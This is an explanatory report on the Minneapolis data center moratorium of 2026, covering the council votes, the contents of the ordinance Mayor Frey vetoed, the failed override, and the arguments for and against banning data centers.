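# The end of Minneapolis's data center moratorium in November 2026

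## What happened, and how Minneapolis makes zoning law

In 2026 Minneapolis, the largest city in Minnesota, stopped approving most new data centers for six months so that it could write permanent rules for them. The City Council passed a data center zoning ordinance on November 12 by 7 votes to 6, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it on November 19, and the council failed to override him on November 20. The moratorium expired on November 21 with no permanent rules in place, as McBride (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*. According to the City of Minneapolis' *Data centers*, the council sent a replacement ordinance to the Planning Commission on the day the override failed, and should take it up on December 17.

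### The council, the mayor and the nine votes

The council has 13 members, one for each ward. An ordinance needs a majority of all 13, or seven votes, even when some members are absent. *The Rules of Order of the City Council* (City of Minneapolis, 2024) then gives the mayor five days, excluding Sundays, to sign the ordinance or veto it with written objections. An ordinance that the mayor returns with neither a signature nor a veto counts as approved. The moratorium took effect without Mayor Frey's signature, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on data center regulations* (2026).

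A vetoed ordinance returns to the council at its next regular meeting, where members vote only on whether to override the veto. An override takes two-thirds of the whole council, or nine of its 13 members, so absences help the mayor. The vote on November 20 was 7-5, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination*. That count is missing one member's vote, which could have raised the yes votes to eight at most.

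The council must also vote on a vetoed ordinance as originally passed, without amending or replacing it. Frey's main objection was to a late amendment that required the council to approve every new data center individually. In his veto letter he wrote that he would sign the framework city staff had first presented, as MPR News reported in *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). Because of this rule, the council could not remove the amendment and pass the rest that November afternoon. It could either find nine votes for the whole text or start over with a new one.

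Council member Jason Chavez told colleagues that they had an opportunity to pass an ordinance the same day "with unanimous consent," according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes* (2026). Normally a member gives notice at one meeting and introduces the ordinance at a later one, and the ordinance then gets two readings on separate dates. Members can waive the notice if everyone present agrees, and in an emergency the council can pass an ordinance in one sitting by a unanimous vote of its full membership. The council had split 7-6 on the subject eight days earlier, so unanimity was unlikely, and the new ordinance went through the normal process.

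City elections are officially nonpartisan, but news outlets track a progressive bloc on the council. Before the data center dispute, the bloc was already two votes short of the nine needed to override a veto. It kept seven seats in the November 2025 election but lost its ability to override Frey, according to Ballotpedia's *Progressives maintain majority on Minneapolis City Council, lose veto override power* (2025). In the previous term, it had occasionally found the two extra votes. The bloc can still pass an ordinance on its own, but Frey can block it with a veto unless two other members vote to override.

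### How a zoning change becomes law

A city's zoning code determines what people may build or operate on each piece of land. Changing it takes longer than passing most ordinances because planners must review the change and the public must have a hearing. The City of Minneapolis' *Zoning code amendment process* sets out the steps. A council member gives notice and, at the next meeting, explains the subject of the change and which chapters of the code it may affect. The city's planning staff then research the options and draft the text. The Planning Commission, an appointed body, holds a public hearing on the draft and makes a recommendation. A council committee reviews the result and makes its own recommendation. Then the full council votes, and the mayor signs or vetoes the amendment. An approved amendment takes effect when the city publishes it.

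None of the recommendations binds the council, and the text can change at every stage. For example, the Planning Commission recommended the approval requirement that Frey objected to, the committee left it out, and the council put it back on the night of the final vote.

State law and the city's own rules determine how many votes a zoning change needs. Minnesota requires approval from two-thirds of a city council to rezone residential land for commercial or industrial use. Most other zoning amendments need only a simple majority of all members, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Counting the Votes on Council Actions*. The data center ordinance got exactly the seven votes it needed.

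A moratorium, by contrast, is an interim ordinance that temporarily stops the city from approving some use of land while it studies that use. In *5.21.26 Scorecard*, council member Whiting (2026) explains that a zoning moratorium takes effect when a member introduces it, not when the council finally passes it. The halt on data centers therefore began on May 21, the day of the first vote. A moratorium would be of little use if developers could rush in applications during months of hearings.

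The city could therefore start a pause in a day, but the permanent rules took most of the six months to write. Staff published a first proposal in mid-August, the Planning Commission scheduled its hearing for October 13, and the council took its final vote nine days before the moratorium was due to end. In case of a veto, the council left its November 12 meeting open and planned to reconvene on November 20, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). That allowed time for an override vote but not for the Planning Commission to review the rules again.

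### The terms in the dispute

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. Minneapolis usually excludes servers that serve only the property they are on, so a company's own server room would normally fall outside the rules. The number of data centers depends heavily on the definition. City staff say downtown has eight that serve tech companies, and that many more around the city meet the computing needs of existing businesses, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Downtown Council CEO calls for veto of data center ordinance*. Adam Duininck, head of the Downtown Council, a business group, guessed in June that downtown had between one and two dozen.

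The vetoed ordinance limited white space, which McLaughlin describes in *Limits on size, location of data centers in Minneapolis narrowly approved* as the floor area used for servers, racks, cooling units and similar equipment. It did not limit the size of the building, so a tower with offices on most floors could be far larger than the cap and still comply.

Every property in the city has primary zoning, which lists the uses allowed there and the conditions attached to them. An overlay district is an extra layer of zoning on top. All properties already have a built form overlay, which, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Built Form Districts Handbook*, does not change the uses that the primary zoning allows. The data center overlay in the vetoed ordinance would have affected use, because a site could not have had a data center until the council approved the overlay there.

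A conditional use permit is permission for a use that the code already allows, provided the applicant meets stated standards. The Minneapolis Planning Commission decides on these permits, and an applicant it turns down has ten days to appeal to the council. Rezonings and code changes always go to the council for final approval, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Planning applications and public hearings*.

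The practical difference is in the reasons a city can give for saying no. Brooklyn Park, a Minneapolis suburb, warns in its notice on a *zoning text amendment* that it cannot deny a conditional use permit "simply because neighbors do not want it." It needs a land-use reason, such as too little parking or inadequate screening. Council member Robin Wonsley complained in an August newsletter, *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis* (2026), that if primary zoning allowed data centers downtown, the council could not legally reject one solely because the community opposed it. Much of the argument over the ordinance is about whether the council should have the power to reject a data center for that reason.

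### A server floor downtown and a hyperscale campus

The term "data center" covers facilities that differ in size by a factor of a hundred. MPR News' *At Minnesota Capitol, pushback from unions, industry halted new regulations* (2026) describes hyperscale data centers as huge warehouses of servers that power cloud computing and artificial intelligence. Their size is usually measured by the electricity they draw, which is often 100 megawatts or more. Fresh Energy (2026), a Minnesota clean energy group, cites one in Indiana that already uses 525 megawatts and has plans to reach 2,200. The 13 data centers the group counted as operating in Minnesota had a combined capacity of 43 megawatts, about a twelfth of what the Indiana site uses now.

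Minneapolis has no hyperscale data center and is unlikely to get one. According to News From The States, planning staff think the city lacks the land for one but has plenty of existing buildings that owners could refit for high-powered server rooms. The nearest hyperscale site is in suburban Rosemount, where Meta is building a campus.

Data center developers want a few floors or a basement downtown. In an interview for MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* (2026), Duininck put a typical project at 10 or 20 megawatts. A suitable building has high ceilings, floors that can bear heavy equipment, and a location where the owner can control the noise. Duininck also argued that downtown has spare electricity, whereas a hyperscale project needs new transmission lines and other infrastructure.

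The model for this is the Sleep Number building, a mattress company's headquarters built around 1980. Duininck says its builders meant it to hold a data center. It still has two floors of offices and a street-level showroom. A previous owner raised its data center capacity, all of it in the basement, from 2 megawatts to 21, and the building sold for $235 million in January 2026, according to Axios' *How data centers could help revive downtowns* (2026).

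Even a "small" data center can use a lot of electricity. Fresh Energy equates 1,500 megawatts with the electricity use of about 1,125,000 homes, and at that rate the Sleep Number basement could use as much as nearly 16,000 homes. The older Minnesota data centers in the group's count average a little over 3 megawatts each. The Sleep Number building's capacity rose tenfold without a new structure going up, which shows that floor area is only a rough guide to power. Council member Aurin Chowdhury warned before the November vote that the industry was fitting more computing power into smaller footprints.

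### Why the question came up in 2026

Demand for AI computing set off a data center building boom across the country, including in Minnesota. The Minneapolis Fed's *massive data centers lay roots in the ninth district* counted 12 proposed hyperscale projects in the state as of October 2025. In February 2026, a crowd at the state Capitol called on lawmakers to slow the boom, and one senator proposed a two-year pause, but resistance from unions and industry stopped new state regulations. Rosemount and its neighbors Eagan and Inver Grove Heights passed their own temporary moratoriums.

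Empty offices gave Minneapolis a local reason as well. City staff told the council that 30 percent of downtown was vacant, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis set to pass sweeping data center regulations*, and Duininck cites 9 million vacant square feet. Office towers have lost much of their value since the pandemic, and homeowners now carry a larger share of the city's property taxes. Some council members saw data centers as a remedy, since one could multiply the value of a half-empty building. By May developers had begun to see them that way too. Duininck knew of "a handful of buildings" under discussion, according to Axios' *Minneapolis council to consider data center pause as downtown interest increases* (2026).

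Minneapolis had written its zoning code with older telecommunications equipment in mind, and the city's first listed goal for the new rules is to define what a data center is. Nearly everyone at City Hall agreed that the code needed specific rules for data centers, but they disagreed about how much those rules should permit.

### The people involved

Frey wants data centers to be part of downtown's recovery, but not the sole use of any building. Duininck has been the most visible advocate outside government. He spent months lobbying council members, took about ten of them through the Sleep Number building, and called publicly for the veto.

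Council members Chowdhury (Ward 12) and Chavez (Ward 9) introduced the moratorium. Chowdhury was also an author of the November ordinance and regards a council vote on each project as the next best thing to a ban. Wonsley (Ward 2), the minority leader, has campaigned for a complete ban. Soren Stevenson (Ward 8), who called opposing data centers "the easiest vote I ever had," has also campaigned for one.

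Elizabeth Shaffer (Ward 7) was also a lead writer of the regulations, but she and Michael Rainville (Ward 3) voted against them once they required the council to approve each project. The rules would affect their two wards most directly, and Rainville complained in June that the moratorium's authors had consulted neither of them, as FOX 9 reported in *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council* (2026). Linea Palmisano (Ward 13) opposed even the moratorium as unnecessary and bad for business. According to Duininck, Palmisano first came to Minneapolis for a job with IBM that existed because of downtown's data centers.

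Two members held positions between these groups. Jamal Osman (Ward 6), the council's vice president, wrote the amendment that exempted many downtown projects from the moratorium, but opposed the approval requirement because he expected Frey to veto it. Jamison Whiting (Ward 11) voted against a ban and then for the ordinance with the approval requirement in it, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council approves regulations for data centers*. The other twelve members split evenly on both questions, so Whiting's vote decided each one.

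## The six-month moratorium and what it left open

The legal basis for the pause was section 462.355, subdivision 4, of Minnesota's statutes, which the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes under the title *Adopt, Amend Comprehensive Plan; Interim Ordinance*. A city can pass an interim ordinance if it is studying a change to its comprehensive plan or land-use rules, has authorized a study, or has held or scheduled a hearing. The purpose must be to protect the planning process and residents' health, safety and welfare. The ordinance may restrict or prohibit any use of land in all or part of the city for up to one year from the date it takes effect.

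Extending an interim ordinance is much harder than passing one. The city must hold a hearing 15 to 30 days before the ordinance expires, and it needs one of three grounds: a government agency has not finished a legally required review, another legally required process is incomplete, or the city had no comprehensive plan when it passed the ordinance. Minneapolis has a plan, and neither of the other grounds obviously applies. Timing was another obstacle, because the hearing would have had to take place between October 22 and November 6, before the council had voted on the permanent rules.

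### Why the pause began without the mayor

The moratorium took effect immediately under the city's own procedure. The City of Minneapolis' *Zoning Code* (2023) lets any council member or the Planning Commission initiate an interim ordinance. Once a member introduces it, staff may not grant or even process new applications on the subject until the council has held a public hearing and made a final decision. If the council rejects the ordinance, staff must promptly process the requests they have held. State law requires an earlier hearing for moratoriums on livestock farming and housing, but not for one on data centers.

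The council only introduced the ordinance on May 21, so Frey had nothing to sign or veto. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council imposes six-month halt on data centers* noted that the interim ordinance did not need his signature. The version the council passed in June did go to him.

### From one year to six months

Chowdhury and Chavez originally proposed a one-year, citywide halt to data centers, with no exemptions. The proposal, legislative file 2026-00446, would add a Chapter 597 to the city code. *Minnesota Moratoria* (mjbommar, 2026), an online list of such pauses in the state, dates it to April 9. The council delayed its vote so that state lawmakers could act first, according to Daily Planet DC's *Minneapolis City Council approves six-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026). A bill introduced in March would have paused new data centers statewide, but the Legislature passed no new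 regulations.

When the council took up the proposal on May 21, Osman offered an amendment that shortened the moratorium from a year to six months and exempted downtown projects under 350,000 square feet. Chowdhury, a sponsor of the proposal, accepted it as a friendly amendment. The council then voted 8-5 to introduce the amended proposal. Council members usually approve introductions unanimously, but they debated this one as they would a final vote because it would take effect immediately.

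The amendment probably secured the moratorium's passage. Whiting voted yes but would not have supported a blanket moratorium, which he thought could deprive the city of jobs and investment. Aisha Chughtai, the majority leader, would have gone further but backed the compromise to make "meaningful progress." She called it shortsighted to think that data centers would solve downtown's vacancies.

The Business, Housing and Zoning Committee held the public hearing on June 16. It heard more than an hour of testimony and voted 5-1 in favor, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis data center pause heads back to City Council*. The full council gave final approval on June 25 by a vote of 7-5, with one fewer yes vote than in May and just enough to pass.

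On the day of the vote, a spokesperson said Frey would spend several days reviewing the ordinance before deciding whether to sign it, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council approves 5-month pause on data center development*. He evidently did not veto it, because the pause ran until November. A veto would have ended the pause in the summer, since supporters had seven yes votes and, even with the one member who did not vote, would have been one short of an override. A later MPR News report that the moratorium took effect without Frey's signature suggests that he let the ordinance become law unsigned, though that description also fits the introduction in May.

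The six-month moratorium ended in November 2026. A one-year moratorium would have lasted until May 2027, so it would have stayed in place while the council tried again after Frey vetoed the permanent rules.

### What the city could and could not approve

For six months, nobody could establish, re-establish or expand a data center in Minneapolis unless the project qualified for the downtown exemption. FOX 9 reported that the ordinance barred the city from granting any zoning approval or any building, construction or demolition permit connected with such a project. Existing data centers could keep operating.

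The city had used this form of ordinance before. In April 2023, Ellison introduced *Amending Title 21 of the Minneapolis Code of Ordinances*, a similar six-month halt on commercial laundries, scrapyards, metal milling and several other industrial uses. It also blocked licenses and administrative waivers, and the six months ran from the date of introduction.

The 2026 exemption covered data centers with less than 350,000 square feet of new or expanded space in an area bounded by Interstate 35W, Interstate 94, Plymouth Avenue and the Mississippi River. The threshold was generous, equal to about 4 percent of all the vacant space that Duininck counts downtown. It limited only floor area, so a project could qualify no matter how much electricity it used. Another Minnesota moratorium on mjbommar's list limits power instead, allowing improvements to existing data centers only if they do not permit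 use above 9 megawatts.

Suppose that in July 2026 the owner of a downtown office tower on Nicollet Mall applied to turn 60,000 square feet into server space. The moratorium would not have affected the project, because the tower is inside the boundary and the project is well under the threshold. City staff would have reviewed the application under the existing zoning code. If the owner had asked for 400,000 square feet, staff would have had to stop the review.

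Suppose that the owner of an old warehouse on East Lake Street, south of Interstate 94, applied the same week to install 5,000 square feet of servers for outside customers. The city could not have approved the project, even though it is a twelfth the size of the downtown one. The owner would have been exempt if they had filed before May 21, because an interim ordinance does not apply to earlier applications. Otherwise, the owner could have asked the council for a hardship waiver, which requires the council to find that the restrictions cause substantial hardship and that an exception would not unduly affect the planning process.

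The moratorium's size threshold applied only downtown, but much of the news coverage would have misled both owners about this. Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) described a halt on data centers larger than 350,000 square feet, and Daily Planet DC opened its story the same way before giving the downtown boundary further down. Whiting's one-line summary of his own vote contains the same error, although his fuller account correctly describes a blanket ban outside downtown. If the threshold had applied citywide, the Lake Street project could have gone ahead, and the moratorium would have stopped very little because the city has hardly any room for a hyperscale campus.

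Reports also differ on how long the moratorium lasted. Audacy's *Minneapolis City Council has imposed a 5-month data center moratorium* and CBS News called it a five-month pause, and Chowdhury spoke on June 25 of "a five-month moratorium ahead of us." They were counting from the final vote, while the ordinance ran for six months from its introduction on May 21. Both counts end on November 21.

### The study of other cities' rules

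On May 21 the council also voted 13-0 to have staff research how other cities in the region and across the country regulate data centers, with attention to urban areas (file 2026-00648). Staff were also to examine how data centers affect tax revenue, the environment and the power grid. The moratorium ordinance separately directed the city's planning and development department to study the effects on communities throughout Minneapolis. Besides providing ideas, this research was part of the legal basis for the moratorium, because state law allows a city to impose one while it studies its land-use rules.

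The resulting report covers how cities across the country regulate data centers and how those rules work in big cities, according to the City of Minneapolis. Staff presented the comparison to the Business, Housing and Zoning Committee on August 18. Committee members discussed how to define a data center, how much electricity and water one needs, and how hard it is to regulate a technology that keeps changing, according to a meeting summary from Govly (2026), a service that tracks government purchasing.

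According to Wonsley's August newsletter, the administration had posted its first proposal for permanent rules a few days earlier. Staff could draw on their own research in writing it, but the committee discussed the comparison with other cities only after the draft was public.

### Whether to pause at all

All 13 members voted for the research, but they disagreed about whether to stop approvals while staff did it. Chowdhury wanted the city to replace its outdated zoning categories and have information and strong protections in place before the industry grew. She also argued that data centers had repeatedly harmed communities of color and places already suffering from environmental injustice. Council President Elliott Payne called six months a practical amount of time to write rules for such a fast-growing industry.

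Speaking in support of the moratorium at the June hearing, Marya Hart of the Sierra Club's North Star Chapter warned that poorly regulated "giant data centers" could pollute water, drain aquifers, raise electric bills and expose neighbors to noise. Those concerns fit a hyperscale campus better than the basement and office-floor projects that developers were discussing in Minneapolis. They are a reason to regulate data centers, but they do not show that the city urgently needed a moratorium.

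Palmisano raised a similar objection, telling the council that data centers "do not pop up overnight," so the city had time to regulate them without a ban that businesses would take as a sign to invest elsewhere. Data centers do take a long time to build, but a developer can file an application much faster, and a moratorium does not cover applications already filed, so a city that waits until a project is visible may be too late to pause it.

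Other opponents worried more about the signal to investors. Rainville called the moratorium "policy by fear, not facts" and said developers invest in cities they have confidence in. Shaffer thought six months was better than a year but still sent the message that Minneapolis was "closed for business." Unions mostly opposed the pause because of the construction work at stake. The Minneapolis Building and Construction Trades Council saw no need for a moratorium, though it acknowledged that the City Council had tried to limit the damage with the shorter term and the downtown exemption.

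A moratorium can also lead to a lawsuit. In February, Eagan adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers, the first by a Minnesota city. Eagan Capital, a data center owner, sued in June for $50,000 in damages, alleging that the city had no authority to suspend development, according to MPR News' *Data centers in Minnesota* (2026). The statute makes it hard to argue that Minnesota cities in general lack that authority, but a court could still find that a particular city had not met the statute's conditions.

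Duininck, the head of the Downtown Council, accepted that the city needed to act but objected mainly to the method. In a June 25 interview with MPR News, he called a moratorium "a bit of a blunt instrument" and said the council could have ordered research or changed the ordinance without one. He wanted the new rules to specify which buildings were suitable and to make water and electricity use more transparent. He also praised Chowdhury and Osman for finding some middle ground, and understood why a council under public pressure would do what many other cities were doing.

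His alternative was realistic. The council ordered the research in a separate vote, and staff could have drafted the same rules on the same schedule without a halt. The moratorium added protection against new applications outside downtown and against very large ones anywhere. Its value depends on whether anyone would have filed such an application, and there is little sign that anyone would have. As of late April, mjbommar's list identified no specific project that the proposed halt would affect. In June, Duininck mentioned two possible sites, a building on Washington Avenue and the basement of the Dayton's Project on Nicollet Mall, but both were part of his case for small data centers downtown.

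The pause therefore probably did developers little direct harm, though it may have affected their confidence in the city. It also gave residents little protection in the area where developers were looking to build. Wonsley blamed corporate lobbyists for that, and in *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis* she called the exemptions "significant loopholes." Throughout the six months, a downtown developer could still seek approval under the outdated zoning categories that Chowdhury wanted time to replace.

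## The vetoed ordinance: its contents, the votes and the failed override

City staff posted their first draft of the permanent rules in mid-August, nearly halfway through the moratorium. The draft treated downtown differently from the rest of the city. Downtown, the primary zoning would have allowed data centers as a conditional use, with a limit on white space, according to Govly's *Data Center Zoning Code Text Amendment* (2026), a summary of an August 17 city planning meeting. The Planning Commission would have decided each application, and the council would have heard only appeals.

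Outside downtown, the draft allowed only smaller data centers, and only after the owner obtained a data center overlay for the site. Owners in seven zoning districts could have applied for an overlay. According to a map by Wonsley's office, those districts covered most of the city's major commercial corridors, including East Lake Street and West Broadway, as well as all of Dinkytown and Cedar Riverside, two neighborhoods near the University of Minnesota. The Lake Street warehouse owner in the earlier example, whose 5,000 square feet of servers the moratorium blocked, might have been able to get approval under this draft.

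Within days the administration took the proposal off the city's website and replaced it with much vaguer language, Wonsley wrote in *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis*. The staff proposal that MPR News described in November dropped the idea of overlays outside downtown and allowed new data centers only downtown.

The August draft already contained the overlay that later led to the veto. Staff had meant it for places outside downtown, where each site would need separate approval. In November the council required it downtown and closed the rest of the city to new data centers. Wonsley objected to the overlay in August and voted for it in November. The two positions are consistent because an overlay would have made data centers possible on East Lake Street but harder to open downtown than under primary zoning.

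### Public comment and the Planning Commission

The city opened a 60-day comment period in August and had received about 1,600 written comments by November 10. MPR News analyzed them and found that the great majority opposed data centers, with nearly half asking for a complete ban. Two labor organizations, the Minnesota AFL-CIO and the Minneapolis Building and Construction Trades Council, wrote to ask the city to allow data centers outside downtown and to raise or drop the size cap.

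CBS News reported the figure as 1,600 residents, but organizations also commented, and the commenters chose to take part rather than being sampled as in a poll. Wonsley's newsletter had urged readers to comment, come to the hearing and organize petitions and rallies. The comments are good evidence that opponents were numerous and motivated, but they cannot show what share of the city wanted a ban.

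A data center developer planned to buy the former Minnesota Star Tribune printing plant in the North Loop, a neighborhood on the edge of downtown. The plant stands next to apartment buildings, so a data center there would have been close to homes despite its downtown address. The developer backed out after a public backlash, according to MPR News.

After its October hearing, the Planning Commission recommended stricter rules than staff had proposed. It wanted a rigid cap of 50,000 square feet of server space, compared with 175,000 in the staff proposal. It also wanted the council to vote on each new data center, which would have reduced the commission's own power over data centers.

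### The November 9 compromise

The council took up both recommendations on Monday, November 9, in its Committee of the Whole, which includes every member. Members who wanted stricter rules tried to pass a full ban, and then a requirement that the council approve each project. Whiting was absent, and both motions failed in 6-6 ties.

The committee then unanimously passed a compromise that capped data centers at 150,000 square feet of server space, much closer to the staff figure than to the commission's. It kept 50,000 square feet as the threshold above which an operator would have to join a renewable energy program. Data centers could open only downtown or in the North Loop, and only in existing buildings with minimal modifications, according to FOX 9. Rainville, who had opposed the moratorium, defended these rules as a way for the city to keep control of data centers instead of leaving it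 to the state.

Three days before the final vote, a spokesperson for Mayor Frey told FOX 9 that he would support the compromise ordinance if members stuck with Monday's plan. Palmisano warned colleagues the same day that Frey would veto a package containing the Planning Commission's stricter amendments, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Minneapolis Narrowly Votes To Make Big Data Centers Buy Green Power*.

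Whiting's absence on Monday may have left the council with three fewer days to negotiate with Frey over the approval requirement before passing the ordinance. Whiting voted for the ordinance on Thursday with that requirement in it, and the same vote on Monday would have broken the tie.

### The votes on November 12

When the full council met on Thursday, it considered the ban first and rejected it, 6-7. Members then voted 7-6 to add the overlay districts, and passed the amended ordinance by the same margin. MPR News lists the final vote by name. The seven in favor were:

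- Elliott Payne (Ward 1)
- Robin Wonsley (Ward 2)
- Soren Stevenson (Ward 8)
- Jason Chavez (Ward 9)
- Aisha Chughtai (Ward 10)
- Jamison Whiting (Ward 11)
- Aurin Chowdhury (Ward 12)

The six against were:

- Michael Rainville (Ward 3)
- LaTrisha Vetaw (Ward 4)
- Pearll Warren (Ward 5)
- Jamal Osman (Ward 6)
- Elizabeth Shaffer (Ward 7)
- Linea Palmisano (Ward 13)

Press accounts give only totals, not names, for the other two votes. CBS News reported that Whiting opposed the ban but backed the ordinance, so the ban's six votes almost certainly came from the ordinance's other six supporters. The overlay amendment probably split the council exactly as the final vote did, because the approval requirement turned Shaffer against the rules.

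Frey's office had endorsed Monday's version of the ordinance but not Thursday's, which he vetoed. Monday's version was a compromise about size, and every member present voted for it. Thursday's was a compromise between a ban and no council vote at all, and it passed with exactly the votes it needed. News outlets called both versions a "compromise," which can make the veto look like a change of mind.

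Supporters of the requirement knew that Frey might veto it. Osman told colleagues that city staff and other members expected the mayor to veto an overlay district. But some council members said they were confident that he would approve the ordinance, according to a KARE 11 report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation. McLaughlin reported that the council tabled some amendments until its November 20 session.

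Passing Monday's version would have been safer. It had the votes and the mayor's support, so it would very likely have become law before November 21. But it would have let downtown projects go ahead without a council vote, which would have settled the question that mattered most to members who wanted a ban.

### What the ordinance required

The final ordinance would have allowed new data centers only downtown. MPR News refers to two zoning districts, while KSTP, as cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, describes two overlay districts. Either way, an owner would still have needed the council's approval for a site in either district.

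The ordinance would have required a data center to go into an existing building, defined as one standing as of January 1, 2027, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. That date was seven weeks after the vote, so a building close to completion could still have qualified, but a developer could not have put up a new one later to house servers.

Servers also had to share the building with another use, but reports differ on the exact requirement. FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council approves data center ordinance* and CBS News reported that a data center could not be the primary use. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the committee's text required at least one other main use. A ten-story building with servers on six floors and offices on four would meet the committee's requirement, though the servers would arguably still be the primary use. The committee's wording is the better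 guide because FOX 9 relied on a council press conference. It also fits Frey's request in August that a data center not be the *sole* use of a building.

The ordinance would have barred servers and related equipment from the first and second floors, leaving those floors for other uses. Reports of the rule do not mention basements, so it is unclear whether the ordinance would have allowed another basement data center like the one in the Sleep Number building.

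Equipment also had to be at least 20 feet from the exterior walls, a rule meant to reduce noise outside that would also have limited size. In a tower with floors 150 feet square, it would have left a 110-foot square for equipment, reducing the space on each floor from 22,500 square feet to 12,100. The Nicollet Mall owner in the earlier example, who wanted 60,000 square feet of server space, would have needed five floors instead of three, even before subtracting elevators and stairs. Reaching the 150,000-square-foot maximum in the same tower would have taken 13 floors.

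Near homes the distance rose to 100 feet, but sources differ on how it was measured. McLaughlin describes a 100-foot setback from the wall where the equipment is up against a residential space. In the same tower, with homes on one side, that would leave a strip 30 feet by 110 feet on each floor, or 3,300 square feet. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that servers had to be 100 feet from any home on a nearby property. If an 80-foot street separated the tower from the homes, the ordinary 20-foot setback would already satisfy that rule. The second reading is more plausible, because the first would have made many downtown buildings nearly useless for data centers and Frey's office had no objection to the committee's standards.

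The ordinance would have limited a data center to 50,000 square feet of white space, or 150,000 if the operator bought renewable power. These limits applied only to white space, although CBS News reported them as limits on the whole facility. The renewable power would have had to cover all the electricity the data center used, not just the share for space above 50,000 square feet, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Operators would have bought the power at a premium price through a program run by Xcel Energy, the local electric utility.

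That gave developers a reason to shrink projects slightly over the threshold. The Nicollet Mall owner would have paid the premium on every kilowatt-hour at 60,000 square feet, but could have avoided it by cutting the project to 50,000.

The ordinance would have required applicants to disclose how much electricity and water they expected to use and how much they expected to run generators. It set no maximum for energy or water use because cities cannot limit either, according to FOX 9. Applicants would also have had to submit a sound attenuation plan explaining how they would reduce noise. The council added a requirement for a decommissioning plan covering what would happen to the equipment and space if the data center stopped working or its owner went out of business.

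Finally, a project that met all of these standards still needed the council to approve an overlay for its site, so its owner could not be sure of approval until the council voted.

| | August staff draft | November 9 committee version | November 12 ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Downtown, plus smaller sites elsewhere | Downtown, including the North Loop | Two downtown districts |
| Approval | Conditional use downtown; overlay elsewhere | No council vote on each project | Council approves an overlay for each site |
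| White space | Limited downtown; staff later proposed 175,000 square feet | 150,000 square feet, with renewable power above 50,000 | Same as November 9 |
| Building | No restriction reported | Existing buildings with another main use | Same as November 9 |
| Distances | No figure reported | 20 feet from outside walls; probably 100 feet from homes | 20 feet from outside walls; 100 feet near homes |
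| Disclosure and plans | Project details, noise measures and coordination with utilities | Expected energy and water use | Expected energy, water and generator use; noise and decommissioning plans |

Most of the physical standards changed little between Monday and Thursday. A downtown owner who could have met the committee's rules could probably have met the final ones too, apart from the council vote. Xcel had told council members of up to eight more potential projects downtown. Duininck told FOX 9 that two or three were in talks and that the ordinance could jeopardize them.

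### The veto and the vote on November 20

Frey vetoed the ordinance on November 19, his deadline to decide. He said the overlay requirement amounted to "a de facto ban," according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor*. He also called the zoning and overlay standards "confounding," as CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes City Council's police chief rejection* reported. The size cap was evidently not the obstacle, since Frey offered to sign the staff framework, with its 175,000-square-foot cap, and his office had already accepted the committee's cap of 150,000.

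The council reconvened the next day to vote on overriding the vetoes of the data center ordinance and of its decision to reject Bill Peterson, Frey's nominee for police chief. Both overrides failed 7-5, according to FOX 9. The absent member was Whiting, according to MPR News' *Mayor Frey vows to keep fighting for his pick* (2026).

Whiting had voted for the ordinance, so only six of its seven supporters were present. If the 7-5 count is right, one of the six members who had opposed the ordinance must have voted to override the veto. Press reports do not name that member. An override was the only sure way to have rules in place when the moratorium expired the next day, so even a member who disliked the approval requirement might have preferred it to having no rules.

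The 7-5 count could also be a mistake. If nobody had switched, the data center vote without Whiting would have been 6-6. FOX 9 may have used the numbers from the police chief override instead. The council had rejected Peterson 8-5, with Whiting in the minority. Vetaw then changed sides, so the override vote without Whiting would have been 7-5. The council's minutes would show which count is correct for the data center vote, but the override would have failed on either count, even with Whiting's vote.

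After the vote, Osman told colleagues that there was currently "no regulation on data centers." Chavez warned that it would be "open season" outside downtown once the moratorium ended and pressed for a new ordinance that day, according to CBS News. The council planned to return to the subject that afternoon. Members could use the amendments they had tabled on November 12 only in a new ordinance.

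The attempt to finish that day failed. According to the City of Minneapolis, the council instead referred a new data center ordinance to the Planning Commission that day, with a public hearing scheduled for December 14. The moratorium expired the day after the referral, more than three weeks before the hearing.

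## The case for banning data centers

On November 12 the City Council voted 7 to 6 against a complete ban on new data centers. Two nights earlier, several dozen people gathered outside City Hall for a "No Data Center Rally," according to MPR News' *Data center regulations up for vote at Minneapolis City Council* (2026). Wonsley told the crowd that data centers had not been shown to benefit regular residents, and blamed them for environmental damage, noise, higher utility bills and contaminated water, CBS News reported.

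### Who profits and who pays

Supporters of a ban object first to who benefits from data centers. Wonsley argued in an August newsletter, *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis*, that data centers exist to make money for technology billionaires. Stevenson told the council in November that downtown should be a place where people, not stockholders, thrive. In this view, most of the investors live elsewhere, while neighbors put up with the noise and everyone on the grid may pay more for power.

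People in the suburbs made the same complaint about a project much smaller than the hyperscale campuses. In June, more than 20 people spoke at a council meeting in Inver Grove Heights about a proposed 5-megawatt facility, half the size of the smallest project Duininck calls typical for downtown Minneapolis. One said that "profits are privatized, and the problems are publicized," according to Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026). Geoff Dittberner of the Minnesota Environmental Justice Table, an advocacy group, warned that residents would be "left holding the bag" when the AI bubble burst. The decommissioning plan in the Minneapolis ordinance partly addressed that worry, but it would be of little use if a bankrupt operator could not pay to carry it out.

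Frey answers that residents would share the gains through their property taxes. In May the mayor said a data center could make the city more affordable if it restored lost tax base with little or no effect on water and energy supplies, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the tax gain is small, Wonsley's description is about right. If it is large, residents do get part of the profit, and the question is whether that share is worth the costs.

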